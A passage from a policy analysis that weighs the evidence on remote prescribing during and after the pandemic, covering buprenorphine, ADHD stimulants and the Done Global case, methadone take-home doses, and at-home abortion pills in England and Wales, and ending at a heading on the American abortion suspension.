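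They also describe several ways the study could have missed harm. It required continuous Medicaid enrollment, so it left out people who died or went to jail, and it counted only overdoses that received medical treatment. Clinicians may have used office visits for the patients they worried about. People who had recently overdosed were less likely to start treatment by telehealth in both states, and they were about four times as likely to overdose again. The adjustment accounts for recorded overdoses, but it can't account for a doctor's sense that a patient was unstable.

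The larger difficulty is that many of the telehealth patients had probably met their clinician already. In *Tele-Buprenorphine Initiations for Opioid Use Disorder Without In-Person Relationships*, McGinty, Ge and colleagues (2025) found 228,598 new buprenorphine treatments between March 2020 and November 2022, using a database of insurance claims that covers 75% of licensed US physicians. Only 22,601 of these treatments (9.9%) began by telehealth, and in 6,313 of those (27.9%) the patient had not seen that clinician in person during the previous two years.

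So only about 2.8% of all new treatments in the data depended on the suspension. Even that may be too high, because some of those patients had probably seen the clinician more than two years earlier, and the Act would have accepted that visit. Uptake this low can hide an effect. Suppose, for illustration, that starting without any examination doubled a patient's risk of overdose, and that the same 27.9% of telehealth patients started that way in Kentucky and Ohio. The other telehealth patients would face the ordinary risk, so overdoses in the whole telehealth group would rise by only about 28%, an increase that both states' confidence intervals include. If the risk tripled, overdoses would rise by about 56%, which both intervals exclude.

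McGinty and colleagues state that nobody had compared outcomes for telehealth patients who had and had not seen the clinician in person. Judging the examination rule requires that comparison. But they cite earlier research in which telehealth patients as a whole engaged more with treatment and overdosed less than patients who started in person.

Retention results were similar among veterans. Frost, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Use of and Retention on Video, Telephone, and In-Person Buprenorphine Treatment*, studied 17,182 Veterans Health Administration patients in the year after the rules changed. Among those starting a new course of treatment, patients with any telehealth visit had 31% higher odds of staying in treatment for 90 days than patients seen only in person (confidence interval 12% to 53%). Patients with at least one video visit were also more likely to stay that long than those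 who used only the telephone.

Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers formed the groups. They counted anyone with at least one telehealth visit during the year as a telehealth patient. Someone who came to the clinic once and never returned therefore counted as in-person, while people who stayed longer had more chances to enter the telehealth and video groups. The groups also differed from the outset. Among in-person patients, 36.5% were homeless or had unstable housing, compared with 23.3% of telehealth patients, although the researchers adjusted for this.

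All of these studies could also understate the benefits of the suspension, because they compare different ways of starting treatment and leave out anyone who would have gone untreated if an examination had been compulsory. The number of people receiving buprenorphine rose during 2020 by 17.6% in Kentucky and 12.4% in Ohio, but a before-and-after count cannot show how much of the rise telehealth caused. The studies also don't measure diversion, so they miss anyone harmed by tablets that a patient sold.

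On balance, the evidence supports letting patients start buprenorphine remotely. A large increase in overdoses among telehealth patients looks unlikely, and retention in treatment was, if anything, better. The evidence is weaker for the claim that the first in-person examination never mattered, because so few of the patients had gone without one.

### Stimulants for ADHD

Stimulants are a harder case for telehealth. They are effective for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but people also take them to study, stay awake or get high, and the diagnosis depends heavily on what patients report. *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Diagnosis, Treatment, and Telehealth Use in Adults*, which reports a national survey from late 2023, estimates that 15.5 million American adults had a current diagnosis. About half of them had used telehealth for ADHD at some point.

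Rao, Lanni and colleagues (2025), in *Telehealth Prescribing of Stimulants for ADHD and Associated Risk*, came closer than the buprenorphine researchers to testing the suspended rule. They asked whether patients who had never met their prescriber in person were more likely to develop an addiction and, separately, whether it mattered if the first prescription came from a telehealth visit. They studied 7,944 patients aged 12 and over at a Boston health system who received their first stimulant prescription between March 2020 and August 2023. Nonacs (2025), in *Telehealth Prescribing of ADHD Medications*, gives the counts.

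| Group | Patients | Any later substance use disorder | Stimulant use disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had met the prescriber in person | 7,224 | 389 (5.4%) | 16 (0.2%) |
| Telehealth only | 720 | 43 (6.0%) | 3 (0.4%) |
| First prescription at an in-person visit | 3,963 | 165 (4.2%) | 2 (0.05%) |
| First prescription at a telehealth visit | 3,981 | 267 (6.7%) | 17 (0.4%) |

Only the first two rows bear on the Ryan Haight Act, and the researchers found no significant difference between them after adjustment. But 91% of the patients had met their prescriber, which left only 720 who had not. Three of those 720 had stimulant use disorder, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.2%, or from half to about five times the rate among patients who had met their prescriber.

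The result that attracted concern is in the last two rows. Patients who received their first prescription at a telehealth visit had 6.18 times the odds of later developing a stimulant use disorder, a diagnosis that covers cocaine and methamphetamine as well as prescription drugs. The confidence interval runs from 1.34 to 28.46, so the true increase could be modest or very large. For other substance use disorders, the odds ratio was 1.15 (interval 0.92 to 1.44), according to the medical reference service epocrates. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where the study took place, warns in *Researchers Find That, Overall, Prescribing ADHD Medications Via Telehealth Does Not Alter* that the finding rests on only 19 cases and could be a coincidence. People at higher risk may also have been more likely to choose telehealth.

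Everyone in the telehealth-only group must have received their first prescription by telehealth, so subtracting that group from the last row leaves 3,261 patients who started by telehealth after meeting the prescriber in person. Fourteen of them (0.43%) developed a stimulant use disorder, compared with 0.42% of the 720 who had never met the prescriber. These figures are unadjusted and the counts are tiny, but they show no sign that an earlier meeting protected patients. Most of the excess cases were among patients who had already met the prescriber, and the Ryan Haight Act would have allowed their remote prescriptions anyway. If telehealth itself raised the risk, restoring the old rule would have prevented few of these cases.

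Joanne Constantin and colleagues at the University of Michigan studied a much larger sample of 77,153 people aged 12 to 64, with private insurance or Medicaid, who started a stimulant in 2021. More than 21,000 started by telehealth. The university's *Does getting ADHD drugs via telehealth increase addiction risk?* reports that 3.7% of the telehealth group were diagnosed with substance use disorder within a year, compared with 3.2% of the others. Telehealth patients more often had depression, anxiety or another psychiatric condition, each of which raises the risk of addiction. After the researchers adjusted for those conditions, the difference disappeared for the sample as a whole.

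It remained for people aged 26 to 34. Constantin suggests that at about the age when young adults can no longer stay on a parent's insurance, they become more independent and have nobody supervising their medication. That may be right, but when researchers examine several age groups, one can stand out by chance. Rao's team also saw higher risk among telehealth patients aged 26 and over, which makes the age pattern worth testing again. But the Michigan comparison is between types of first visit, so like most of the buprenorphine research, it mixes patients who had met their prescriber with patients who had not.

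### Done Global

Done Global, a California start-up, sold monthly subscriptions for online ADHD care. In June 2024 the Justice Department announced the arrests of the company's founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody. The department alleged that Done had arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million stimulant pills and taken in more than $100 million. It called the case its first criminal drug distribution prosecution over telemedicine prescribing through a digital health company.

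According to the Justice Department, Done spent millions of dollars on deceptive social media advertising and made it hard for clinicians to turn patients away. It kept first appointments under 30 minutes, limited the information prescribers could see and told them to prescribe stimulants even to members who did not qualify. The company did not pay clinicians for follow-up visits, and subscribers could have a refill request sent automatically every month. In November 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted He and Brody of conspiring to distribute controlled substances and of conspiring to commit health care fraud. The drug charges carry a maximum sentence of 20 years.

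Companies other than Done also drew attention. The University of Michigan notes that several firms began offering ADHD care entirely online after 2020, and that state authorities took action against some of them over how they supervised prescribing.

If the examination requirement had been in force, Done could not have operated lawfully as it did. Its clinicians would have needed to meet every new subscriber in person, and opening or renting clinics across the country would have made growth slower and more expensive. Investigators would also have had an easy case, since they could have shown that no examination took place instead of arguing about whether a particular patient had ADHD.

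An in-person examination would not necessarily have improved the prescribing. The Ryan Haight Act sets no minimum length for the visit and does not say what the clinician must check. A company could have kept appointments short and discouraged refusals in a rented office, as the Florida "pill mills" of the 2000s did when they handed out opioids to patients who came in person. Prosecutors faulted how Done paid and instructed its clinicians, which the Act does not regulate.

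Prosecutors won convictions of He and Brody under the older requirement that prescriptions have a legitimate medical purpose, which the DEA never suspended. But the arrests came more than four years after the suspension began, and by then the pills had gone out. Some went to people who did have ADHD, so the 40 million pills can't all be counted as harmful. Still, the case suggests that an examination rule limits how fast a bad company can grow, while the law on legitimate prescribing lets the government punish it afterward.

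Cohort studies could easily have missed what happened at Done. Rao's team studied a single academic health system, whose doctors had no reason to resemble Done's and whose records may have missed care that patients received elsewhere. Insurance data cover more providers, but Done's subscribers paid the company directly for their appointments, so an insurer might have a record of the pills and none of the visit. Researchers who identify telehealth patients by their visit claims would then leave these patients out or put them in the wrong group. McGinty's team included only clinicians who had practiced continuously from 2018 to 2022 and treated opioid addiction every year, which favors established practices over newcomers.

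These studies can therefore show that ordinary clinicians prescribed about as safely by video as in person without contradicting the evidence of serious abuse from the Done convictions. Average effects in good clinics do not measure how much harm a few bad companies cause. State prescription databases would be a better source, because pharmacies report prescriptions to them regardless of who wrote the prescription or how the patient paid for the visit. Researchers could use them to identify prescribers with unusually high volumes and link those prescribers' patients to coroners' records.

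### The permanent replacement

The DEA's final rule of December 2, 2026 keeps the examination requirement but exempts clinicians who hold a special registration for telemedicine, another of the Act's seven exceptions. To register, clinicians must qualify and accept extra duties. Those without a registration will again have to see a patient in person first, unless a different exception applies.

A Telemedicine Prescribing Registration will cover Schedules III to V. An Advanced Telemedicine Prescribing Registration will add Schedule II, which includes ADHD stimulants. Kuntz (2026), in *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule*, lists the seven specialties that qualify for the advanced version: psychiatry, hospice care, palliative care, long-term care, pediatrics, neurology and oncology. Psychiatric nurse practitioners and physician assistants can qualify with either a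 certification in the specialty or a practice agreement with a registered physician. Unless exempt, clinicians will also need a DEA registration for each state where they treat patients remotely, at $55 each every three years.

For opioid addiction, DEA and HHS's *Expansion of Buprenorphine Treatment via Telemedicine Encounter* (2025) allows any DEA-registered clinician to start buprenorphine treatment remotely after checking the prescription database of the patient's state. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) reported that a telephone call is enough for the first six months' supply, after which the patient needs a video or in-person visit. The agencies postponed the rule twice, and it took effect on December 31, 2025. Clinicians who use it do not need the new special registration, because the rule rests on a separate exception in the Act. The 2023 proposal was stricter and would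 have required an in-person visit within 30 days of a remote start.

Both rules rely mainly on prescription databases as a substitute for seeing the patient in person. Each state's database lists the controlled drugs pharmacies have dispensed to a patient, so a clinician can see whether someone is already getting the same drug from another doctor. Clinicians with a special registration will have to check the databases for the patient's state, their own state and any state that shares data with either. They must also check the database for any other state where they have reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription, such as one where the patient spends the winter.

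A database check can replace only part of what an examination does. It is probably better than an examination at finding patients who collect prescriptions from several doctors, since a doctor can't see that by looking at them. But it can't detect someone who is inventing symptoms for the first time, so a new Done subscriber with no history of stimulant use would have passed.

### What DEA dropped, and why

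The DEA's January 2025 proposal for the special registration included several stricter conditions. After receiving 6,475 comments, the DEA removed or weakened the conditions that medical and telehealth groups had opposed most strongly.

| Proposed in January 2025 | Final rule | Main reason or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Check prescription databases nationwide | Check only the states described above | DEA concluded that a nationwide check was impracticable |
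| Telemedicine must account for less than half of a clinician's Schedule II prescriptions | Dropped | Medical groups warned that it would disrupt care |
| Clinician and patient must be in the same state for Schedule II prescriptions | Dropped | Telehealth groups said clinicians would have to turn patients away |
| Separate registration for telemedicine platforms | Dropped for now | Telehealth groups opposed it as a barrier to care |

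DEA explains the first of these changes most clearly. It abandoned the nationwide check after reviewing the comments and state law. The American Medical Association's *DEA strikes balance in telemedicine rule for controlled substances* reports that the association had called the check impracticable and burdensome. The American Psychiatric Association had told the agency that the 50% cap could cause "significant disruptions in patient care", according to Psychiatric News' *New Rule Allows Controlled Substance Prescribing Via Telehealth* (2026).

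These arguments are about practicality and access. In the rule's executive summary, the DEA says it "believes" the new prescription, record-keeping and reporting requirements are necessary to limit diversion, but it cites no measurement of diversion during the nearly seven years of suspension. The summary also doesn't compare outcomes by specialty, which would help explain why a neurologist may start a new patient on Adderall by video and a family doctor may not. The specialty list is a reasonable guess about who is trained to prescribe these drugs, but researchers haven't tested it yet.

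The discarded conditions were also the ones most relevant to a company like Done. The 50% cap would have ruled out working only online for clinicians who prescribe Schedule II drugs, since they would write all of those prescriptions by telemedicine. The same-state requirement would have made a national service harder to staff. Platform registration would have put the company under DEA supervision, along with the individual prescribers. DEA and HHS had described the platforms covered by that requirement as intermediaries "integral" to the relationship between clinician and patient, and prosecutors described Done in much the same way.

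The cap and the same-state requirement, however, would have restricted a careful psychiatrist who treats rural patients entirely by video as much as a careless company. Dropping platform registration is harder to defend on safety grounds, because registration would have targeted the businesses that set clinicians' pay and the length of appointments. The DEA could still return to the idea, since it has said only that it is not pursuing it "at this time".

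*ATA Action Applauds Landmark DEA Final Rule Establishing Permanent Special Registration* (Cardillo, 2026) gives the telehealth industry's view of the result. ATA Action, the advocacy arm of the American Telemedicine Association, welcomes a framework that can accommodate "fully virtual" nationwide practices, with no new limits on patient numbers or prescription length. It still has four objections. Primary care doctors can't obtain the advanced registration. Pharmacists have no guidance on which telemedicine prescriptions should make them suspicious, so some may refuse valid ones. The duty to check any state where a patient might fill a prescription has no clear limit. Individual states may also add restrictions.

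The complaint about pharmacists should also concern people who worry about safety. A pharmacist is the last person able to stop a bad prescription. Without guidance, a cautious pharmacist may turn away a patient with a real need, while a less cautious one may fill every prescription.

### A slow start for the new checks

The deadline for clinicians to switch is August 15, 2027, but the DEA does not expect to open applications until about June 15, which leaves them roughly two months to apply. Those who apply in time may keep prescribing while the agency considers their applications.

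Pharmacies must begin reporting special registration prescriptions on January 1, 2028, but clinicians need not file their own annual reports until 2032, five years after the rule takes effect. The DEA says it is phasing in these duties because the new system requires operational and technological changes. A company could therefore grow for several years before its clinicians had to file a report, as Done grew for several years before the arrests. Pharmacy reports should give the DEA an earlier warning if it analyzes them promptly.

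Researchers may also get the comparison they have lacked since 2020 in August 2027. Family doctors will then lose the ability to start new patients on stimulants without an in-person examination, while psychiatrists who register will keep it. A difference-in-differences study could compare what happens to the two groups' new patients before and after the deadline. Some patients will switch between the two kinds of clinician, and the researchers would have to follow them. They would also need state prescription databases for the period before the deadline, because the pharmacy reports begin more than four months after it.

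## Taking methadone and abortion pills outside the clinic

Before 2020, some patients had to visit a clinic to get their drugs as well as to be examined. Most Americans who took methadone for opioid addiction had to swallow each day's dose while staff watched. Abortion patients in England and Wales had to take the first of two drugs at a clinic, and American patients had to collect it in person from a certified prescriber. In 2020, a judge suspended the American abortion rule, and officials suspended the other two.

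Watching a patient drink methadone protects the patient and anyone else who might buy, borrow or find the dose, while a clinic visit before an abortion mainly protects the patient. Researchers who follow patients can therefore measure most of the harms the abortion rules were meant to prevent, but they will miss many of the people the methadone rule was meant to protect.

### Why clinics watched patients take methadone

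Like buprenorphine, methadone relieves withdrawal and craving. It also slows breathing, and a daily dose that suits a long-term patient can kill a child or an adult who does not use opioids. *Examination of methadone involved overdoses during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kaufman, Kennalley and colleagues, 2023) notes that concentrations from the same dose can differ 17-fold between people. It also cites earlier British research in which methadone deaths fell sharply after England and Scotland introduced supervised dosing.

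Since 1972, federal law had allowed only certified clinics to dispense methadone for addiction. Most patients had to attend five or six mornings a week, and those who did well could gradually earn take-home doses.

Daily attendance may also lead patients to give up treatment if they can't fit it around a job or a long drive. *Impact of guidance issued during COVID-19 to expand take-home doses* (Cousins, Durand and colleagues, 2026) cites a global review that found death rates were six times higher after people dropped out, with the greatest risk in the first four weeks. Supervision could therefore lead to deaths by driving patients away, even if it prevents others by limiting diversion.

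### The March 2020 allowance

On March 16, 2020, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the federal agency that certifies methadone clinics, relaxed the rule through its *Opioid Treatment Program (OTP) Guidance* (2020). States could now request a blanket exception that let stable patients take home 28 days of doses. Less stable patients could take home up to 14 days of doses if the clinic believed they could handle them safely.

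A patient got more take-home doses only if the state asked for the exception and the clinic chose to use it. Later guidance from SAMHSA lists seven states and territories that declined, including Michigan and Wisconsin. Many clinics in participating states changed their practice little. Columbia University's *No Spike in Overdoses with COVID-era Expansion of Methadone Access* describes a study of 1,200 new patients in which more than half of the sites barely increased take-home doses. National figures may therefore understate any effect of the extra doses, good or bad.

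### National death counts

The best-known defense of the allowance comes from Christopher Jones of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and colleagues, who counted monthly overdose deaths with and without methadone from January 2019 to August 2021 (Healio, 2022). Methadone's share of the deaths fell from 4.5% to 3.2%, according to *To address the fentanyl crisis, greater access to methadone is needed* (2024), from the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA). Nora Volkow, NIDA's director at the time, co-wrote Jones's study, which concludes that the changes "have not been associated with adverse outcomes".

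A falling share is weak support for that conclusion, because methadone's share would shrink whenever other overdose deaths grew faster, and fentanyl was killing many more people in those years. With these two percentages, the number of methadone deaths would have risen if total overdose deaths rose by more than about 41%. Harris, Long and colleagues also object to the measure in *Methadone-involved overdose deaths in urban and rural communities* (2025). They reanalyzed the Jones data and found no correlation between methadone deaths and other overdose deaths before the allowance, so the other deaths were a poor guide to how methadone deaths would have changed without it.

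Methadone deaths jumped in April 2020. Kleinman and Sanches (2023), in *Methadone-involved overdose deaths in the United States*, used an interrupted time series starting in 2007 and estimated 105 more deaths a month than the earlier trend predicted (confidence interval 74 to 137). About half of the extra deaths involved no fentanyl or other synthetic opioid, so fentanyl alone can't explain the jump. Methadone accounted for 26.5% of the growth in overdose deaths without synthetic opioids, a large share for a drug involved in only 3.6% of all US overdose deaths from January 2018 to June 2022 (Penn LDI, *Opioid Prescriptions Can Lead to Misuse and Poor Job Performance*). But that growth was much smaller than the growth in all overdose deaths, most of which was driven by fentanyl. Kleinman and Sanches call their results a "cautionary addition" to the more reassuring studies.

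Kaufman and colleagues urged more study before the government made the allowance permanent. They reported that the methadone death rate rose by 48%, from 6.5 per million people in 2019 to 9.6 in 2020. The 2020 rate was higher in states that shipped more methadone to addiction clinics, but was unrelated to how much methadone doctors prescribed for pain. They also cited Vermont's medical examiner, who found that two-thirds of the state's methadone deaths involved diverted methadone.

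The 48% figure is less reliable than it looks. The 9.6 is a simple average of the rates in 50 states and Washington, DC, so Rhode Island counts as much as California. The CDC withholds very small counts to protect privacy, and the researchers entered those as zero, so a state that went from nine deaths to ten would appear to have gone from zero to ten. Kaufman and colleagues list other explanations for the rise. Clinics had also cut back urine tests and counseling, and medical examiners may have listed methadone on death certificates when newer drugs went undetected.

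The timing suggests that the pandemic caused much of the jump. Deaths had already surged in April, but Harris and colleagues expected even the earliest clinics to adopt the allowance to need four to six weeks to change their practice. National deaths then declined while the allowance remained in force. In *Racial, Ethnic, and Sex Differences in Methadone-Involved Overdose Deaths* (2023), deaths fell by 3.1 a month after April 2020, compared with 1.4 a month before, although the difference between those trends was not statistically significant. Still, national data cannot show how high deaths would have been in 2020 without the allowance.

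### States that never relaxed the rule

Harris (2024), in *Methadone Take-Home Policies and Associated Mortality*, looked for that counterfactual by comparing three states that refused the allowance (Hawaii, Montana and Wisconsin) with 41 states and Washington, DC, that had accepted it. The first and last rows of the table are calculated from her estimates.

| Monthly methadone deaths | Places that accepted | Three states that refused |
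|---|---|---|
| Trend level in March 2020 | About 193 | About 5 |
| Jump in April 2020 | 98 (51%) | 2.6 (51%) |
| Change per month afterwards | −2.31 | −0.12 |
| That change as a share of the April level | −0.8% | −1.5% |

Deaths jumped by the same percentage in states that had relaxed supervision and in states that had not. Harris attributes the jump to the pandemic and concludes that relaxing supervision did not increase deaths.

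Another result in her paper seems to contradict this. A standard difference-in-differences calculation gave 53 additional deaths a month in the places that accepted the allowance (confidence interval 39 to 67). Harris says this estimate mostly captured the disruption of the pandemic, which is plausible partly because the calculation compares absolute numbers rather than percentages. If the pandemic raised methadone deaths by half everywhere, a group with 193 deaths a month would have about 97 more, and a group with five would have two or three more. The difference of about 94 deaths would look like an effect of the policy even though the pandemic caused it.

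The same reasoning weakens one finding in the allowance's favor. Harris reports that deaths later fell significantly faster in the places that accepted the allowance. This is true in absolute numbers, but in percentage terms deaths fell faster in the three states that refused it.

The comparison group is the main weakness. The refusing states had only about five deaths a month, so the true change there could have been anything from a slight fall to more than a doubling, and the matching 51% may be due to chance. The groups were also less distinct than they appear, because Harris counted Indiana as an accepting state through June 2022 even though it returned to the old rule in July 2021. Her study is evidence against a very large effect on deaths, but it can't show whether there was a moderate one.

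### States that went back

Three larger states relaxed the rule and then restored it: Ohio in March 2021, Indiana in July 2021 and Florida in May 2022. *U.S. states opting out of expanded methadone take-home policies and associated mortality* (Roy, Buonora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with 16 states that kept the allowance. The shock of April 2020 had reached both groups before the three states restored the rule, so it was less likely to distort the comparison.

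If supervised dosing prevented deaths, deaths should have fallen in the three states relative to the other 16. Roy and colleagues instead estimated a statistically insignificant rise of 0.02 methadone deaths per 100,000 people per quarter. The abstract and full text both give the confidence interval as −0.03 to 0.47, but the upper figure looks like a misprint. An interval of this kind should extend about equally far on both sides of the estimate, and the reported p-value of 0.47 implies an upper limit near 0.07.

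The lower limit matters more because it is the largest fall in deaths that restoring the rule could plausibly have caused. Based on counts in the urban-rural study by Harris and colleagues, there were about 0.27 methadone deaths per 100,000 people per quarter nationally after the allowance began. A fall of 0.03 would be about a tenth of that. But when Roy's team adjusted for other overdose deaths, the interval widened to between −0.13 and 0.11. A fall of 0.13 would be nearly half the national rate, so although the first model suggests that supervision was doing little, the adjusted model does not rule out an effect large enough to matter.

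Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too little data to detect small changes. They had only 12 quarters of observations after the three states restored the rule, because Ohio relaxed it again after about a year and Florida acted late. But where the CDC had withheld a small count, they filled in a value that favored the view that restoring supervision saved lives, and they still found no benefit.

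### Small-town counties

Harm in some places might not show up in the national figures. Harris and colleagues divided US counties into six types, from the centers of large cities to rural areas, and fitted a separate interrupted time series to each. Methadone deaths jumped in April 2020 in every type, though not significantly in the most rural one. In large cities they then fell, and the monthly trend was 1.4 deaths lower than before the allowance. In counties centered on towns of 10,000 to 49,999 people, the trend was 0.33 deaths a month higher than before (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.60).

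The monthly number of methadone deaths in these counties had been falling by 0.27 each month, then stayed nearly flat after April 2020. Harris and colleagues describe this as an increase in deaths, but their counterfactual assumes that the decline would have continued, from about 12 deaths a month to about five by mid-2022. That assumption may be too optimistic for a period when fentanyl was spreading. Testing six types of county also raises the odds that one will stand out by chance.

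The researchers don't treat the result as a reason to restore daily attendance. They suspect that rural clinics used the allowance less, so their patients gained little from it, and that people in small towns had less access to naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. They admit this is speculative because nobody systematically recorded how many patients received extra doses. Researchers would have needed the same data to test the opposite explanation, that take-home methadone was killing people in places with little emergency help.

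### What happened to patients

In Ontario, researchers could see which patients received the extra doses. *Association Between Increased Dispensing of Opioid Agonist Therapy Take-Home Doses* (Gomes, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) followed 21,297 people for up to six months after the province relaxed its guidance. The clearest results are for the 5,852 who had been collecting methadone every day.

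| Events per 100 people per year | Began take-home doses | No change | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid overdose | 6.9 | 9.5 | 0.73 (0.56 to 0.96) |
| Left treatment | 51.0 | 63.6 | 0.80 (0.72 to 0.90) |
| Interrupted treatment | 19.0 | 23.9 | 0.80 (0.67 to 0.95) |

A hazard ratio below 1 means that the event happened at a lower rate among people who began taking doses home. The whole confidence interval for overdose lies below 1, which is evidence of a lower rate and not just a lack of evidence of harm. Patients who already collected methadone weekly were also less likely to leave treatment if they received a longer supply, and their overdose rate did not differ significantly.

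Doctors chose who got the extra doses, though, and presumably favored patients they trusted. The researchers weighted the groups to make their recorded characteristics similar, but caution that unrecorded differences may remain. Cousins and colleagues add that the study counted overdoses only among people in treatment. It would therefore exclude anyone outside treatment who died after buying an Ontario patient's spare methadone.

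The Columbia study instead compared 600 people who entered methadone treatment in 2020 with 600 who entered in 2019. Retention and adverse events such as overdose were similar over six months, even though the 2020 group used more opioids and methamphetamine. But because so many clinics barely changed their schedules, the two groups may have received fairly similar supervision.

### Deaths among people who were not patients

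England relaxed supervised dosing faster than most American clinics did. At the start of the first lockdown, most patients there who had been taking a supervised daily dose switched to collecting one or two weeks' supply. *Methadone and buprenorphine-related deaths* (Aldabergenov, Reynolds and colleagues, 2022) examined coroners' cases from the first three months of the lockdown, separating people with a methadone prescription from people without one. It forecast the 2020 figures from the trend since 2016.

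| Methadone deaths, March 23 to June 22 | 2019 | Forecast for 2020 | Reported for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed methadone | 45 | 44 | 55 |
| Not prescribed methadone | 46 | 43 | 80 |

People without a prescription accounted for 37 of the 48 deaths above the forecast. Allowing for late reports, the researchers projected 157 methadone deaths in all, 64% more than in the same months of 2019. Deaths involving buprenorphine barely changed.

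Diversion would produce this pattern, which the American studies could not have detected because US death certificates do not show whether the person was a patient. The pattern does not prove diversion, because lockdown also cut people outside treatment off from outreach workers and naloxone, and street heroin became harder to find. Sekeris, Algahtani and colleagues (2023), in *Trends in deaths following drug use in England*, found that methadone deaths stayed high into 2021 while deaths from heroin and morphine fell. Opioid deaths of all kinds fell from an average of 125 a month in 2019 to 117 in 2021. Some people who died after taking someone else's methadone might otherwise have died from heroin.

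Evidence from other countries is also mixed. Cousins and colleagues cite a French study that found more methadone overdoses, fatal and nonfatal, from March to August 2020. They also cite a Ukrainian study in which patients stayed in treatment longer and fewer died. Their project will separate Irish methadone deaths by whether the person was in treatment, which would make it one of the few studies able to check the English result.

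NYU Grossman School of Medicine counts seven studies out of nine that found no significant increase in overdoses or other adverse events. Several of those studies analyze the same American death certificates and share the same limitation, which makes the tally less reassuring. The evidence on patients favors longer take-home supplies, but the risk to other people remains unsettled. The most direct evidence on that risk suggests some harm when a country relaxes supervision for nearly everyone at once.

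### The permanent methadone rule

SAMHSA made the allowance permanent before researchers had resolved that question. It published the final rule, *Medications for the Treatment of Opioid Use Disorder* (2024), on February 2, 2024. The temporary exemption would have expired on May 11, according to Mondaq. The rule took effect on April 2, and SAMHSA's *42 CFR Part 8 Final Rule* gave clinics until October 2 to comply.

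A patient can now take home up to seven days of doses during the first two weeks of treatment, up to 14 days from day 15, and up to 28 days from day 31. AATOD (2024), the association that represents methadone clinics, says the rule replaces fixed criteria for take-home doses with a clinician's judgment of risks and benefits. Patients also no longer have to attend counseling to get their medicine.

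The American rule goes further than most of the evidence. The Ontario patients were already in treatment when they received extra doses, but an American clinic may now send a patient home with a week's supply at the start of treatment. The Columbia study followed new patients, but at clinics that mostly kept their old schedules. The clinician's assessment now replaces the old schedule as the safeguard, and its quality will vary from clinic to clinic.

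Stricter state laws still apply, and Vital Strategies, a public health organization, notes that clinics often set tighter limits than either state or federal law requires. Filter's *With New Final Methadone Rule, SAMHSA Isn't Coming to Save Us* reports that some patients received take-home doses for a few months of the pandemic and then abruptly lost them. Their clinics decided to restore supervision even though federal law had not changed.

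### Why abortion patients had to visit a clinic

A medical abortion uses two drugs. Mifepristone blocks a hormone that the pregnancy needs, and misoprostol, usually taken a day or two later, makes the womb contract and empty. The main danger a clinic visit might reveal is an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb, usually in a fallopian tube. The drugs do not end it, and if the tube ruptures, the patient can bleed to death. Pain and bleeding are warning signs, but they are also normal effects of the pills, so a patient at home may wait too long to seek help.

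A visit also lets staff check how far the pregnancy has advanced, since complications become more common later. They can speak to the patient alone, in case someone is pressuring her.

Suspending in-person dispensing in the United States removed less support for these checks than the British change did. In England and Wales, patients could already take misoprostol at home, but they had to take mifepristone at an approved clinic or hospital, where providers routinely performed an ultrasound scan. The US rule required only that patients collect mifepristone in person. Since 2016, the drug's label had let them swallow it at home, and federal rules did not require a scan.

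### The British cohort

On March 30, 2020, England's health secretary allowed patients to take both abortion drugs at home until the end of the tenth week of pregnancy. Wales did the same. Providers could then assess patients by telephone or video and mail them the pills.

*Effectiveness, safety and acceptability of no-test medical abortion (termination of pregnancy) provided via telemedicine* (Aiken, Lohr and colleagues, 2021) compared 52,142 patients treated shortly before and after the change. The study covered about 85% of medical abortions in England and Wales at the time.

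| Outcome | Before, all seen in person | After, mixed service |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 22,158 | 29,984 |
| Abortion completed successfully | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Serious complications | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| At or before six weeks of pregnancy | 25% | 40% |

No safety outcome was significantly worse after the change. Patients waited an average of 4.2 days less for treatment, which explains why more of them had early abortions. In 11 cases, the pregnancy turned out to be more than ten weeks along.

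Staff in the mixed service used screening questions to identify patients with signs of ectopic pregnancy or uncertain dates, so about 39% of patients after the change still had a scan or other in-person assessment. The study therefore shows that selective scanning worked about as well as scanning nearly everyone, but not how safe the pills would be if providers mailed them to anyone who asked.

The complication figures are less certain than the size of the study suggests. Each group had fewer than ten serious complications, so chance could hide a sizable difference. The providers also relied on their own records, and a patient who went straight to a hospital emergency department might never have told the clinic. The researchers did not link every patient to her hospital records.

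The pandemic may have made this problem worse. Sekeris and colleagues cite a fall of about 42% in hospital attendance by adults in England during the first lockdown. Some abortion patients with milder complications probably stayed home too, which would make the later group look healthier than it was. The fall in attendance is less likely to have hidden many ruptured ectopic pregnancies or major hemorrhages, because few people can manage those at home. The study is good evidence that remote care did not cause a large rise in severe complications, but weaker evidence about infections or incomplete abortions.

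### The vote in England and Wales

Ministers in London planned to restore the clinic requirement at the end of August 2022. The Welsh government had already decided to keep home use. Baroness Sugg, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment to a health bill that would make the approval permanent in England and Wales. The House of Commons backed it by 215 votes to 188 on March 30, 2022, with MPs voting without instructions from their parties.

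Opponents argued that a caller can lie about how pregnant she is, and a later criminal case supported their point. During the first lockdown, a woman who was 32 to 34 weeks pregnant misled the provider about her dates and obtained pills by telephone. A scan would almost certainly have prevented her from getting them. A court jailed her in 2023, but the Court of Appeal reduced and suspended the sentence. Critics also say that a nurse on the telephone can't be sure who else is in the room, or whether the caller is the person who will take the pills.

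Supporters reply that such cases are very rare, while bringing back compulsory visits would delay care for tens of thousands of patients a year. They add that a controlling partner can also stop someone from reaching a clinic, and that patients who can't travel may buy pills online without medical advice. The 11 late cases that Aiken and colleagues found suggest that wrong dates were uncommon, but their study could not measure coercion well because patients under pressure may not disclose it. In June 2025, MPs voted by more than three to one against bringing back compulsory in-person consultations.

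### The American suspension and its removal

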